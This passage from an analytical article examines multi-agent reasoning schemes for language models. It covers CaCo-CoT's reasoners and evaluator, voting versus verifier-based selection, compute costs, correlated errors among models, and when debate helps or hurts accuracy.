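| GPT-3.5-turbo | Com2Sense | 70.1 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | BoolQ | 71.7 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude 2 | ScienceQA | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| Claude 2 | Com2Sense | 75.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Claude 2 | BoolQ | 73.4 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 76.7 |

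CaCo-CoT has the best score in every row. With one worked example in the prompt, it again scored highest on all three tests with both models, beating the best alternative by 0.6 to 4.7 points.

The baselines were weak, though. A plain chain did worse than a direct answer in all six rows, so on Com2Sense, for example, much of CaCo-CoT's lead over a plain chain comes from recovering accuracy that the plain chain lost. Self-consistency may also have been at a disadvantage, because it depends on variety among the chains, and the model could choose each word only from the most likely candidates that together made up half the probability. Ten chains from Claude 2 scored exactly the same on ScienceQA as one chain, as one would expect if the ten were nearly identical.

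### Where the gain came from

Tang and colleagues also tested the scheme on ScienceQA by adding its parts one at a time, apparently using GPT-3.5-turbo. This test is more informative than the comparison with other methods.

| System | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 81.79 | 84.85 |
| One structured reasoner | 84.40 | 85.93 |
| Vote of three structured reasoners | 85.79 | 87.71 |
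| Three structured reasoners and an evaluator | 87.01 | 88.94 |

Without a worked example, the whole scheme gained 5.22 points over a plain chain of reasoning. Half of that, 2.61 points, came from making the reasoner explain the concepts and answer sub-questions. Voting added 1.39 points and the evaluator 1.22. With a worked example, the explanations and sub-questions added 1.08 points, voting 1.78 and the evaluator 1.23. In both cases, most of the improvement came from the steps before evaluation.

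The evaluator's gain of 1.22 points is about 27 questions out of 2,224. Judging by the scores for each subject, about 21 were in natural science, five in social science and only one in language, the subject of the questions about the memory card and the dictionary page. With a worked example, the evaluator's net gain was also about 27 questions, but the social science score fell from 99.2% to 96.8%, a loss of three questions out of 125.

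It is hard to know how much to conclude from 27 questions. The plain chain scores 81.79% on ScienceQA in this comparison but 78.4% in the table of main results, although the model and the questions appear to be the same. That unexplained difference is nearly three times the evaluator's contribution.

A proper test would compare the two systems question by question. Let b be the number of questions that only the system with the evaluator answered correctly, and c the number that only the vote answered correctly. Their difference is 27. By the usual approximation to McNemar's test, the result is significant at the 5% level if

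(b − c) / √(b + c) > 1.96

which requires b + c to be below about 190. If the evaluator corrected 40 answers and spoiled 13, the ratio is 3.7 and the gain is very unlikely to be luck. If it corrected 120 and spoiled 93, the ratio is 1.85, which falls short. The paper gives neither number.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) compares its own new voting rule with a plain majority vote on 8,099 questions where the vote was not lopsided. Only the new rule was right on 366 of them, and only the majority was right on 185. The difference between those counts is 7.7 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

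Tang and colleagues measure final answers, not how many errors the evaluator caught or introduced. Those counts matter beyond statistical analysis because an evaluator that corrects 27 wrong answers and spoils no right ones behaves very differently from one that corrects 120 and spoils 93, though both produce the same score. The scores also don't show how often a right answer came from a faulty chain of reasoning.

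### The parts of the scheme

Tang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the score on Com2Sense. With GPT-3.5-turbo, removing the reasoner's explanation of concepts lowered the score most, from 73.5% to 69.6%. Removing the evaluator's final reconsideration lowered it to 71.1%, a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 points for non-causal evaluation and 1.5 for counterfactual evaluation. With Claude 2, removing the explanation also caused the largest loss, 3.8 points.

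GPT-3.5-turbo scored 70.1% on the same statements when it answered directly, without reasoning. Without the explanation, the reasoners and evaluator therefore did slightly worse than a direct answer. The four losses add up to 11.1 points, more than the 9.9 points by which the full scheme beat a plain chain, so the components depend on one another and their contributions can't simply be added.

Tang and colleagues note in their limitations that reasoners can reach the right answer when given the relevant background knowledge. This and the large effect of the explanation suggest that recalling the facts was a bottleneck. For such questions, looking up the facts might help more than adding a round of evaluation.

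### Elapsed time and total calls

More than 86% of the cases ended after one round, and Tang and colleagues put the expected elapsed time at 2.356 agent calls, or about 1.18 rounds. The reasoners run in parallel, so a round takes as long as two calls, one for reasoning and one for evaluation.

The cost depends on the total number of calls. With three reasoners, a round needs at least four calls, so 1.18 rounds need about 4.7. With two reasoners, they need about 3.5. Rounds without a consensus need more calls, because the evaluator has to check two chains. Self-consistency with ten chains makes ten calls, but it can make them all at once, so it takes only as long as one call. CaCo-CoT therefore makes fewer calls but takes longer to answer. The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because a structured chain is longer than a plain one and the evaluator also has to read it.

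The paper comes closest to matching the number of model calls when it compares two reasoners and an evaluator with a vote of three reasoners. Without a worked example, the evaluator setup scored 86.51% and the vote 85.79%, a difference of 16 questions. With one, the scores were 88.31% and 87.71%, a difference of 13. The evaluator setup still made more calls than the vote whenever it needed a second round.

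### Weighting the votes or picking the best chain

CaCo-CoT's evaluator can veto the majority's answer. If an evaluator scores each chain, two other rules are possible. A weighted vote counts each chain's vote in proportion to its score. Best-of-N returns the answer of the highest-scoring chain, regardless of the votes.

A plain vote between two reasoners is useless when they disagree, because it ends in a tie. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a plain vote between two answers from a small Qwen model scored 70.0% on competition mathematics, slightly below the 71.0% for a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely next word. Weighting the two votes by a verifier's scores raised the result to 72.7%.

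In larger groups of chains, many low scores can outweigh a few high ones. Suppose forty chains on the nail question answer A with a score of 0.3 each, and ten answer C with a score of 0.9 each. A wins the weighted vote by 12 to 9, even though the evaluator has judged the chains well. Drawing 500 chains instead of 50 would not help, because both totals would grow tenfold. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a weighted vote stays wrong however many samples one draws, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

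Best-of-N would pick C here, but it has the opposite weakness. A single bad chain can win if the evaluator scores it too highly, and this becomes more likely as the number of samples grows. If each bad chain has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.9, the chance that at least one of forty bad chains does so is 87%.

Experiments tend to favour the weighted vote. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) found that it did best on all four datasets tested, though on two of them its lead over a plain vote was small and shrank as samples were added. With many samples, best-of-N did worse than even the plain vote. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that the weighted vote beat both alternatives on a mathematics competition when there were eight or more samples. However, these results are for mathematics problems, where a shared misconception is less likely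 to win a vote.

Whether an evaluator can improve on a vote also depends on the question. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates questions by whether most of the model's 32 samples were right. Voting was nearly perfect on questions where most were right, so a verifier added nothing. The verifier helped only on the remaining questions, where voting could do no better than a random pick, but nobody knows in advance which questions those are.

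### Where the weights come from

Weighting votes by a score helps only if answers with higher scores are more often correct. Sakai and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, rate how likely its own answers were to be true. The highest-rated quarter of answers were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. Weighting votes by these ratings would have been worse than counting all votes equally.

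Their own method weights votes by agreement. They drew 128 samples per question from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group keeps most of its vote if its eight samples agree, but if they disagree, it passes much of its vote to groups whose written reasoning is similar to its own. Those groups may pass it on again.

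A minority of m groups overturns a majority of k groups, in a simplified model with n = k + m groups and two answers, when

n (r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m

Here r₁ is the ratio of votes the majority passes on to votes it keeps, λ₁ is the share of the passed votes that crosses to the minority, and r₂ and λ₂ are the same quantities for the minority. In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer for unrelated reasons and six chose the right one for similar reasons. The minority won because the left side was 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, which exceeded the majority's lead of 4.

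The method raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2% with the same 128 samples. It needs no evaluator, but its formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. On an engineering question, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, so the method chose that answer.

Another approach is to combine several verifiers. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) has each verifier approve or reject an answer, then picks the answer with the most approvals. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) compares this rule with other methods, including its own, Weaver, which learns how much weight to give each verifier. The table shows the percentage of right answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 100 answers to each question. A reward model is a model trained to score answers.

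| Rule | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 28.3 | 46.6 |
| Majority vote | 30.5 | 56.4 |
| One top-ranked reward model | 25.4 | 53.4 |
| Ten reward models together | 22.1 | 49.4 |
| Counted approvals | 31.4 | 55.2 |
| The model checks its own answers | 32.2 | 53.0 |
| Weaver | 47.1 | 67.2 |

Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score 25%, so the reward models did not help there. Only Weaver clearly beat the majority vote on both tests, which suggests that knowing which verifiers to trust matters more than having many of them. All the rules used the same 100 answers, but the comparison does not adjust for the compute needed to run the verifiers on every answer, which the majority vote does not require.

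The paper also reports a ceiling of 95.2% on GPQA, the score with a perfect verifier that picks a right answer whenever one is present. On multiple-choice questions, this ceiling is weak evidence of the model's ability, since 100 blind guesses at four options would almost certainly include the right one.

### Spending the same compute on more chains

Money spent on an evaluator could buy more chains to vote on. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off. If a system writes S solutions, checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, then its cost, in units of one solution, is

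C = S(1 + λV)

The trained verifier wrote checks up to twice as long as the solutions. At the maximum length, generating one solution and checking it 32 times takes as much compute as generating 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 solutions. Doing this for 16 solutions therefore takes as much compute as voting on 1,040.

The verifier looked efficient when judged by the number of solutions, because it matched a plain vote with a quarter as many. When the two were compared at equal compute, the vote did better at smaller budgets. On competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, picking the solution the verifier scored highest took eight times as much compute to match the vote. It eventually beat the vote's best result by 3.8%, but used 128 times the compute. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so a large enough budget favours the verifier. Verification helped most on the hardest problems. Singhi and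 colleagues also recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks as the budget grows.

This result does not transfer directly to CaCo-CoT, which checks only one chain per round when the reasoners agree, so its evaluator uses far less compute than 32 checks of every solution. Singhi and colleagues also tested best-of-N, and a weighted vote might have made better use of the same scores. But their work does show that justifying the evaluator would require a comparison missing from CaCo-CoT's evidence, between three reasoners plus an evaluator and about five structured reasoners plus a vote.

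A builder can also reduce the compute each check needs. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) favours verifiers that give a score without first writing out their reasoning, particularly when compute is limited. But a score alone doesn't identify which step was wrong.

A rule that selects among finished chains can't return the right answer if none of them reached it. CaCo-CoT's evaluator can, because it gives its own answer, as it did with "room". *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the verifier while the model is writing the chain. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with a probability that depends on estimates of whether the step is correct and whether the chain so far is likely to lead to the right answer. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five proposed steps at random,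 favouring those with better estimates. It then takes a vote over the answers from several chains written this way.

The program uses the second estimate because a step can be correct but useless, like a restatement of the question. The element of chance is meant to keep a mistaken verifier from steering every chain into the same error. Fadeeva and colleagues report better average accuracy than voting and search methods. Five rejections occurred in about 46% of steps even when the verifier's influence was at its weakest setting, so the program often had to use a step it had already rejected, although they call this case relatively infrequent.

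### Checking only when the models disagree

Evaluation takes less compute if the system reserves it for doubtful cases. Conditional majority voting, a method in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, takes a vote only if the first answer gets a low score. It beat ordinary voting over a wide range of compute budgets. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) applies the same idea to the evaluator, which runs several quick checks of a chain and adds a slower one only if they disagree.

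Disagreement is a useful but incomplete signal. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a vote of three samples with a debate between two agents on 300 questions that require several facts in sequence. They tested two small models and limited each method to 960 tokens (word fragments) of output per question. The debate scored higher with Llama-3.1-8B (43.7% to 40.3%), but the vote scored higher with Ministral 3 8B (49.0% to 47.0%).

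They then used the debate only when all three samples gave different answers. This scored 45.0% and 50.7% with the two models, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the better fixed method for each, but neither gain was statistically significant. Although the limits were equal, the debates typically used several times as many tokens as the votes.

The breakdown for Llama shows why the gain was small:

| Vote of three samples | Questions | Debate corrected | Debate spoiled |
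|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three samples differed, debate corrected 16 answers and spoiled few. But the other 31 of its 47 corrections came when at least two samples agreed, so a system that starts a debate only when all three differ would miss most of the mistakes that debate could correct. Hu and colleagues describe those 31 (66%) as cases where the vote was unanimous and wrong. Their counts imply that only 17 (36%) were unanimous, since debate spoiled 18 unanimous answers and the reported net loss was one. The other 14 were two-to-one splits.

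CaCo-CoT has an advantage here because its evaluator reads a chain even when the reasoners agree. But the evaluator must be able to leave a good answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues also had Llama criticise its own answer in the 127 unanimous cases, and it changed every one, though about half had been right. Their prompt required a reason why the answer might be wrong, which may explain the result. Anyone who writes a similar prompt for an evaluator should first test it on chains known to be good.

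### Declining to answer

CaCo-CoT always returns an answer, even after four rounds of disagreement. A system could instead abstain, or let individual evaluators abstain. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) lets each verifier abstain and takes the majority verdict of the rest. This keeps uninformed verdicts out of the vote, but if four of five verifiers abstain, the fifth decides alone. A builder should therefore also set a minimum number of votes.

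The same paper considers trusting only the verifier that did best on a small set of labelled examples. This avoids diluting a good verifier's verdicts with those of bad ones, but it cannot do better than that one verifier, which may not be the best overall because the set is small.

Whether the whole system should abstain depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and no answer is worth 0, then answering is worthwhile when the probability p of being right satisfies

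p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The builder can estimate that likelihood from past cases with the same pattern of verdicts, such as a unanimous vote that the evaluator upheld, or a fourth round without agreement. If the answers in cases without agreement after four rounds were right only 55% of the time, the system should send such questions to a person.

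## Whether agreement among models is independent evidence

When three reasoners agree on an answer and an evaluator upholds it, how strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on how likely they were to make the same mistake.

Suppose three models vote on questions with two options, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the models always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

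Whether voters err independently matters even more when they are unanimous. If three voters are each right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.008, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they always err together, every answer is unanimous and only 80% are right.

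### The effective number of voters

Most groups of models fall between these extremes. To place a group of three on the scale, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, use the formula

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the voters' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always right or wrong together. For n voters the formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

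The formula for n_eff comes from survey sampling. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between votes raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and n_eff is the number of independent votes whose average would have that variance. Three voters count as 3/1.4 = 2.14 independent ones when ρ = 0.2, and as 3/2.6 = 1.15 when ρ = 0.8. Adding voters brings n_eff closer to 1/ρ but never above it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of judges. With ρ = 0.4, even a thousand voters count as fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

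The majority's accuracy can vary even when the effective number stays the same. Suppose three voters are each right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.25, so that n_eff is 2. If they err either alone or all together, never in pairs, the majority is right 92% of the time, which is more often than with independent voters. If they err alone or in pairs, but never all together, the majority is right 76% of the time. A low n_eff is a good reason to distrust a unanimous vote, but a builder who has labelled questions should also measure the majority's accuracy directly.

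### Mistakes that models share

Using models from different developers does not ensure that their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. With independent errors, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

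Some questions are hard for everyone, which makes errors coincide even if the judges share no bias. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the pairs by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But a question can be hard for models without dividing people. The label counted as correct was the one that most of 100 annotators chose, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Such readings can't fully explain the result, because n_eff was 1.99 on RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two responses and has labels that don't depend on an annotator vote.

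Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy improved on the plain vote by only 0.2 points. Weaver, by contrast, gained a lot by learning which verifiers to trust, perhaps because Kohli's judges were all about equally accurate, so weighting them made little difference.

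The evidence is mixed on whether models from different families are more independent. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. But the panel contained only two same-developer pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a wider gap among 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, a pair of judges from one family would count as 1.31 independent judges and a pair from two families as 1.49, which is a real improvement but still far from two.

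Choosing more accurate models doesn't make their errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on the same wrong answer. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, which cut the panel from nine judges to seven, n_eff fell to 1.93. The smaller panel alone would have lowered it only to about 2.09.

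High confidence does not rule out a shared error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of 46 difficult science questions, and the wrong answers they shared had high confidence scores. The sample is small, and the paper calls this comparison exploratory.

Some of the correlation between models' forecasting errors comes from the unpredictability of events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. Part of that 0.77 would remain whichever models were chosen, because two forecasters who correctly give an event a 70% chance will miss by the same amount whenever it fails to happen.

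### What happens when models read one another

Models can also lose independence by reading one another's answers. Batra and colleagues tested this on 2,400 questions, 800 each on knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety. They used three small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each run, three copies of one model answered alone and then debated for three rounds, reading the other copies' latest responses before each new answer. In a control condition called reflection, each copy had the same number of turns but saw only its own responses.

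The majority answer after debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by 1.2 points with Qwen, 0.5 with Llama and 1.2 with Gemma. The Llama gain could easily be due to chance. The vote used one answer from each copy and the debate used four, although Batra and colleagues describe the vote as matched for compute. Debate was substantially more accurate than reflection, which had the same number of turns, only with Llama, whose accuracy fell when it revised its answers alone.

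The copies also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points with Qwen, 7.4 with Llama and 3.6 with Gemma. Unanimous answers may still be just as reliable after debate, because debate makes right answers unanimous too. For example, if the copies were unanimous on 50% of all questions after reflection and unanimously wrong on 5%, and those shares were 80% and 8% after debate, one unanimous answer in ten would be wrong in both cases.

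In longer runs on 600 questions, Batra and colleagues examined the questions on which the copies had initially disagreed. Based on the correlations between their answers, the three copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. After that much debate, counting the votes gives a builder little more information than reading one of them. In the shorter runs, groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

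Another experiment tested whether a copy that changed its answer did so by reasoning through the question again. The researchers forced the copy to answer after it had read the round's message but before it had written anything. With Qwen, 65.4% of the answers that changed in debate were already fixed at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. A model may therefore settle on its new answer before it writes the explanation, as with the chains whose removal left the answer unchanged.

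A copy that decides early isn't necessarily deferring blindly, because the other copies' messages contain reasoning as well as answers. With Qwen, seeing only the others' answers multiplied the odds of the rival answer over the copy's own by about 1.8 on average, while seeing only their reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. The copy might have recognised a good argument, but its new explanation shouldn't count as a separate check on that argument.

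### Debate against a plain vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, comparing three forms of debate among the copies with a vote on their first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%.

The Qwen average is misleading because the vote's whole lead came from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when the arithmetic is left out.

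Choi and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model in which each agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose an agent puts weight 6 on C, the right answer to the nail question, and 4 on A, so that it chooses C 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself and adds one unit of weight for each. On average three of the five are C, so the new probability is

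(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

Belief in C may rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Under the same model, debate can do worse than voting. A majority vote of five independent agents, each right 60% of the time, is right 68% of the time. If the same agents debate until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60%, the group's accuracy falls to 60%.

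However, the result assumes that agents only count answers. Under this assumption, a sound argument for C has no more influence than a bad argument for A, so debate cannot help. The small gains in *Who Convinced Whom?* suggest that real models can sometimes distinguish sound arguments from bad ones.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested larger groups of small models on harder questions. These came from GSM-Hard, which has school mathematics problems with awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has university-level questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. Ten copies of one model each answered a question, then revised their answers over further rounds, either after reading the other nine responses or on their own, which the paper calls self-correction. In both cases, a vote decided the final answer.

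| Model | Test | One copy, one answer | Self-correction | Debate | Tokens, self-correction | Tokens, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6,170 | 17,401 |
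| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 12,831 | 28,631 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7,009 | 18,723 |

Debate scored below self-correction in every row, though the Llama differences are too small to be conclusive, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, agents scored higher after reading solutions to unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading solutions to the problem they were solving.

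Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways debate fails. One is conformity, where agents adopt the most common answer among their peers. Qwen did so 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard, although this figure may include agents that would have given that answer anyway.

Agents can also show fragility, where reading other solutions disrupts reasoning that was going well. Ministral agents that had the right answer lost it 70.0% of the time on GSM-Hard and 14.8% of the time on MMLU-Hard. The length limit may account for some of the losses on GSM-Hard, where agents could write only 350 tokens per turn. The researchers had raised the limit on MMLU-Hard because Ministral in particular often failed to finish in the required format.

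The last failure is in the vote, which can discard a right answer that some agents still give. With Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the group returned it on only 20.7%. Recovering those answers would require an evaluator that can identify them.

### Where debate has helped

Debate has a better chance when the participants differ enough to notice each other's mistakes. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debate in ten groups built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When a group with one of each voted on its first answers, it scored 57.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, and 86.8% on school mathematics. Debate raised those scores to 63.4% and 90.2%. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2%, so a user would have done better to ask only that model. On commonsense questions, debate lowered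 accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points.

Assigning roles may help too. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine questions and a vote scored 82.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 272 questions, in which case the difference was five questions. But on school mathematics, with roles such as mathematician and lawyer, the vote scored 93.7% and no form of debate scored above 89.0%.

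The most favourable results come from *CRAwDAD*, a study by Vamosi and Forkert presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026. They used 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, each with an answer calculated from a formal causal model. Qwen3-32B or a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered first, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and the second could reply once more. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. The gains were larger on counterfactual questions, such as whether a student would have scored lower without coffee.

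This is close to the division of labour between a reasoner and an evaluator, and the stronger model benefited from the weaker one's criticism. The questions also suit criticism, since a critic can point to a wrong formula or an arithmetic slip. But Vamosi and Forkert compare debate only with a single answer from each model. They don't report the score for a vote over several Qwen3 samples, so the gain may come partly from the extra attempts. Schemes such as CaCo-CoT build all their agents on one model, so they chose two different ones, but both descend from Qwen base models.

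### Small models and frontier models

Most of these debates used models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to the strongest current models. Choi and colleagues repeated two of their tests with Qwen2.5-32B. The vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate scored 94.0%, and they tied at 86.7% on a test of completing everyday descriptions. This check is useful, but it covers only two tests, and the model answers most of the questions on both correctly.

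Correlated errors are the problem most likely to persist in newer models, because Kohli found them among models that were near the frontier in 2025, and greater accuracy has so far gone with more correlation. Conformity may not persist. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 political and social questions with GPT-5.6 models and two open models. Between 92% and 97% of the final choices matched the initial ones, whereas small models had collapsed into consensus. But the questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the models were resisting bad arguments or ignoring good ones.

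Qian also found that the tone of the instructions largely determined how much agreement the models reported. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile, but their positions hardly changed. A builder should therefore compare the evaluator's own answer with the reasoner's, as CaCo-CoT does, and give little weight to whether the evaluator says it agrees.

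### Choosing the evaluator and what it sees

An evaluator from a different family is the better default, provided that it is good enough at the task. But the brand is a weak guide, and a builder with labelled questions can check how far two models' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio

(both wrong with the same answer) / (at least one wrong)

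Suppose a reasoner gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a candidate evaluator, answering alone, gives the same wrong answer to 10 of those 20. If the evaluator also gets 10 questions wrong that the reasoner got right, the ratio of shared wrong answers to questions that either model got wrong is 10/30, or 33%. If it gets 40 such questions wrong, the ratio falls to 10/60, or 17%, so the worse evaluator looks more independent. The share of the reasoner's mistakes that the evaluator repeats is a better figure for choosing an evaluator, and it is 50% in both cases. The builder can separately measure how often the evaluator is wrong when the reasoner is right.

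The evaluator shouldn't know who wrote the chain. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses in a debate, so that a model read a peer's response as its own earlier one, without changing a word. This multiplied the odds in favour of that response's answer by about 2.1 with Qwen, 3.0 with Llama and 3.7 with Gemma. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. Uncertainty about hard questions can't explain the effect, because the text stayed the same, though it may explain much of the self-preference in earlier studies. The models may have shown a tendency to stay consistent with what they had apparently said before, rather than a preference for their own work, but either is equally undesirable in an evaluator. Removing the label is easy, but it won't remove any preference for a familiar style, which is another reason to use a different model.

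Claims about reliability had a similar effect. Describing a peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of its answer by between 1.8 and 6.7, depending on the model. Calling the peer a professor had a much smaller effect. A real track record is legitimate evidence about an answer, but the builder can use it when weighting the votes instead of showing it to the evaluator. An evaluator that sees the record while checking the steps may accept a bad step from a reasoner with a good record.

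The same reasoning supports hiding the vote count, although none of these studies tests this with an evaluator. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied the number of peer responses given to each Qwen agent. On GSM-Hard, agents adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time with two peer responses and 73.4% with nine. Even two peer responses may therefore be enough to sway a model. CaCo-CoT's evaluator needs a rival answer, but not the number of reasoners that chose it.

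### Voting before discussion and overturning majorities

Reasoners and evaluators should record their answers before they read anyone else's. The builder can then take a vote and measure how correlated the answers are before any discussion influences them. A discussion that follows is useful for the specific objections it produces, which someone can check, rather than for the agreement at the end.

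*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of counting models' votes only after they have debated. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds and then voted. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two things a word refers to, the published counts imply that the three models were unanimous on 182 questions and right on 152 of them, or 84%. They split two to one on the other 150, and the majority was right on 129, or 86%. On this benchmark, a unanimous vote after the debate was no more reliable than a split one.

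Across all six benchmarks, the models split two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of them, about a quarter. Always siding with the minority would therefore be wrong about three-quarters of the time. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to read the debates and decide didn't work either. It overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times. That net loss falls just short of significance by the test used earlier for CaCo-CoT's evaluator (24/√164 = 1.87).

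He and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as how many endorsements each side received, whether the minority kept its position and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. The program overturned the majority only when the classifier gave the minority a high enough chance of being right. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points.

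That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then reported results on. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. Eleven of the correct reversals came from school mathematics, where a minority can show that the majority has made an arithmetic error. On commonsense questions, where the minority was right in 47% of the splits, the program made only three correct reversals and two wrong ones.

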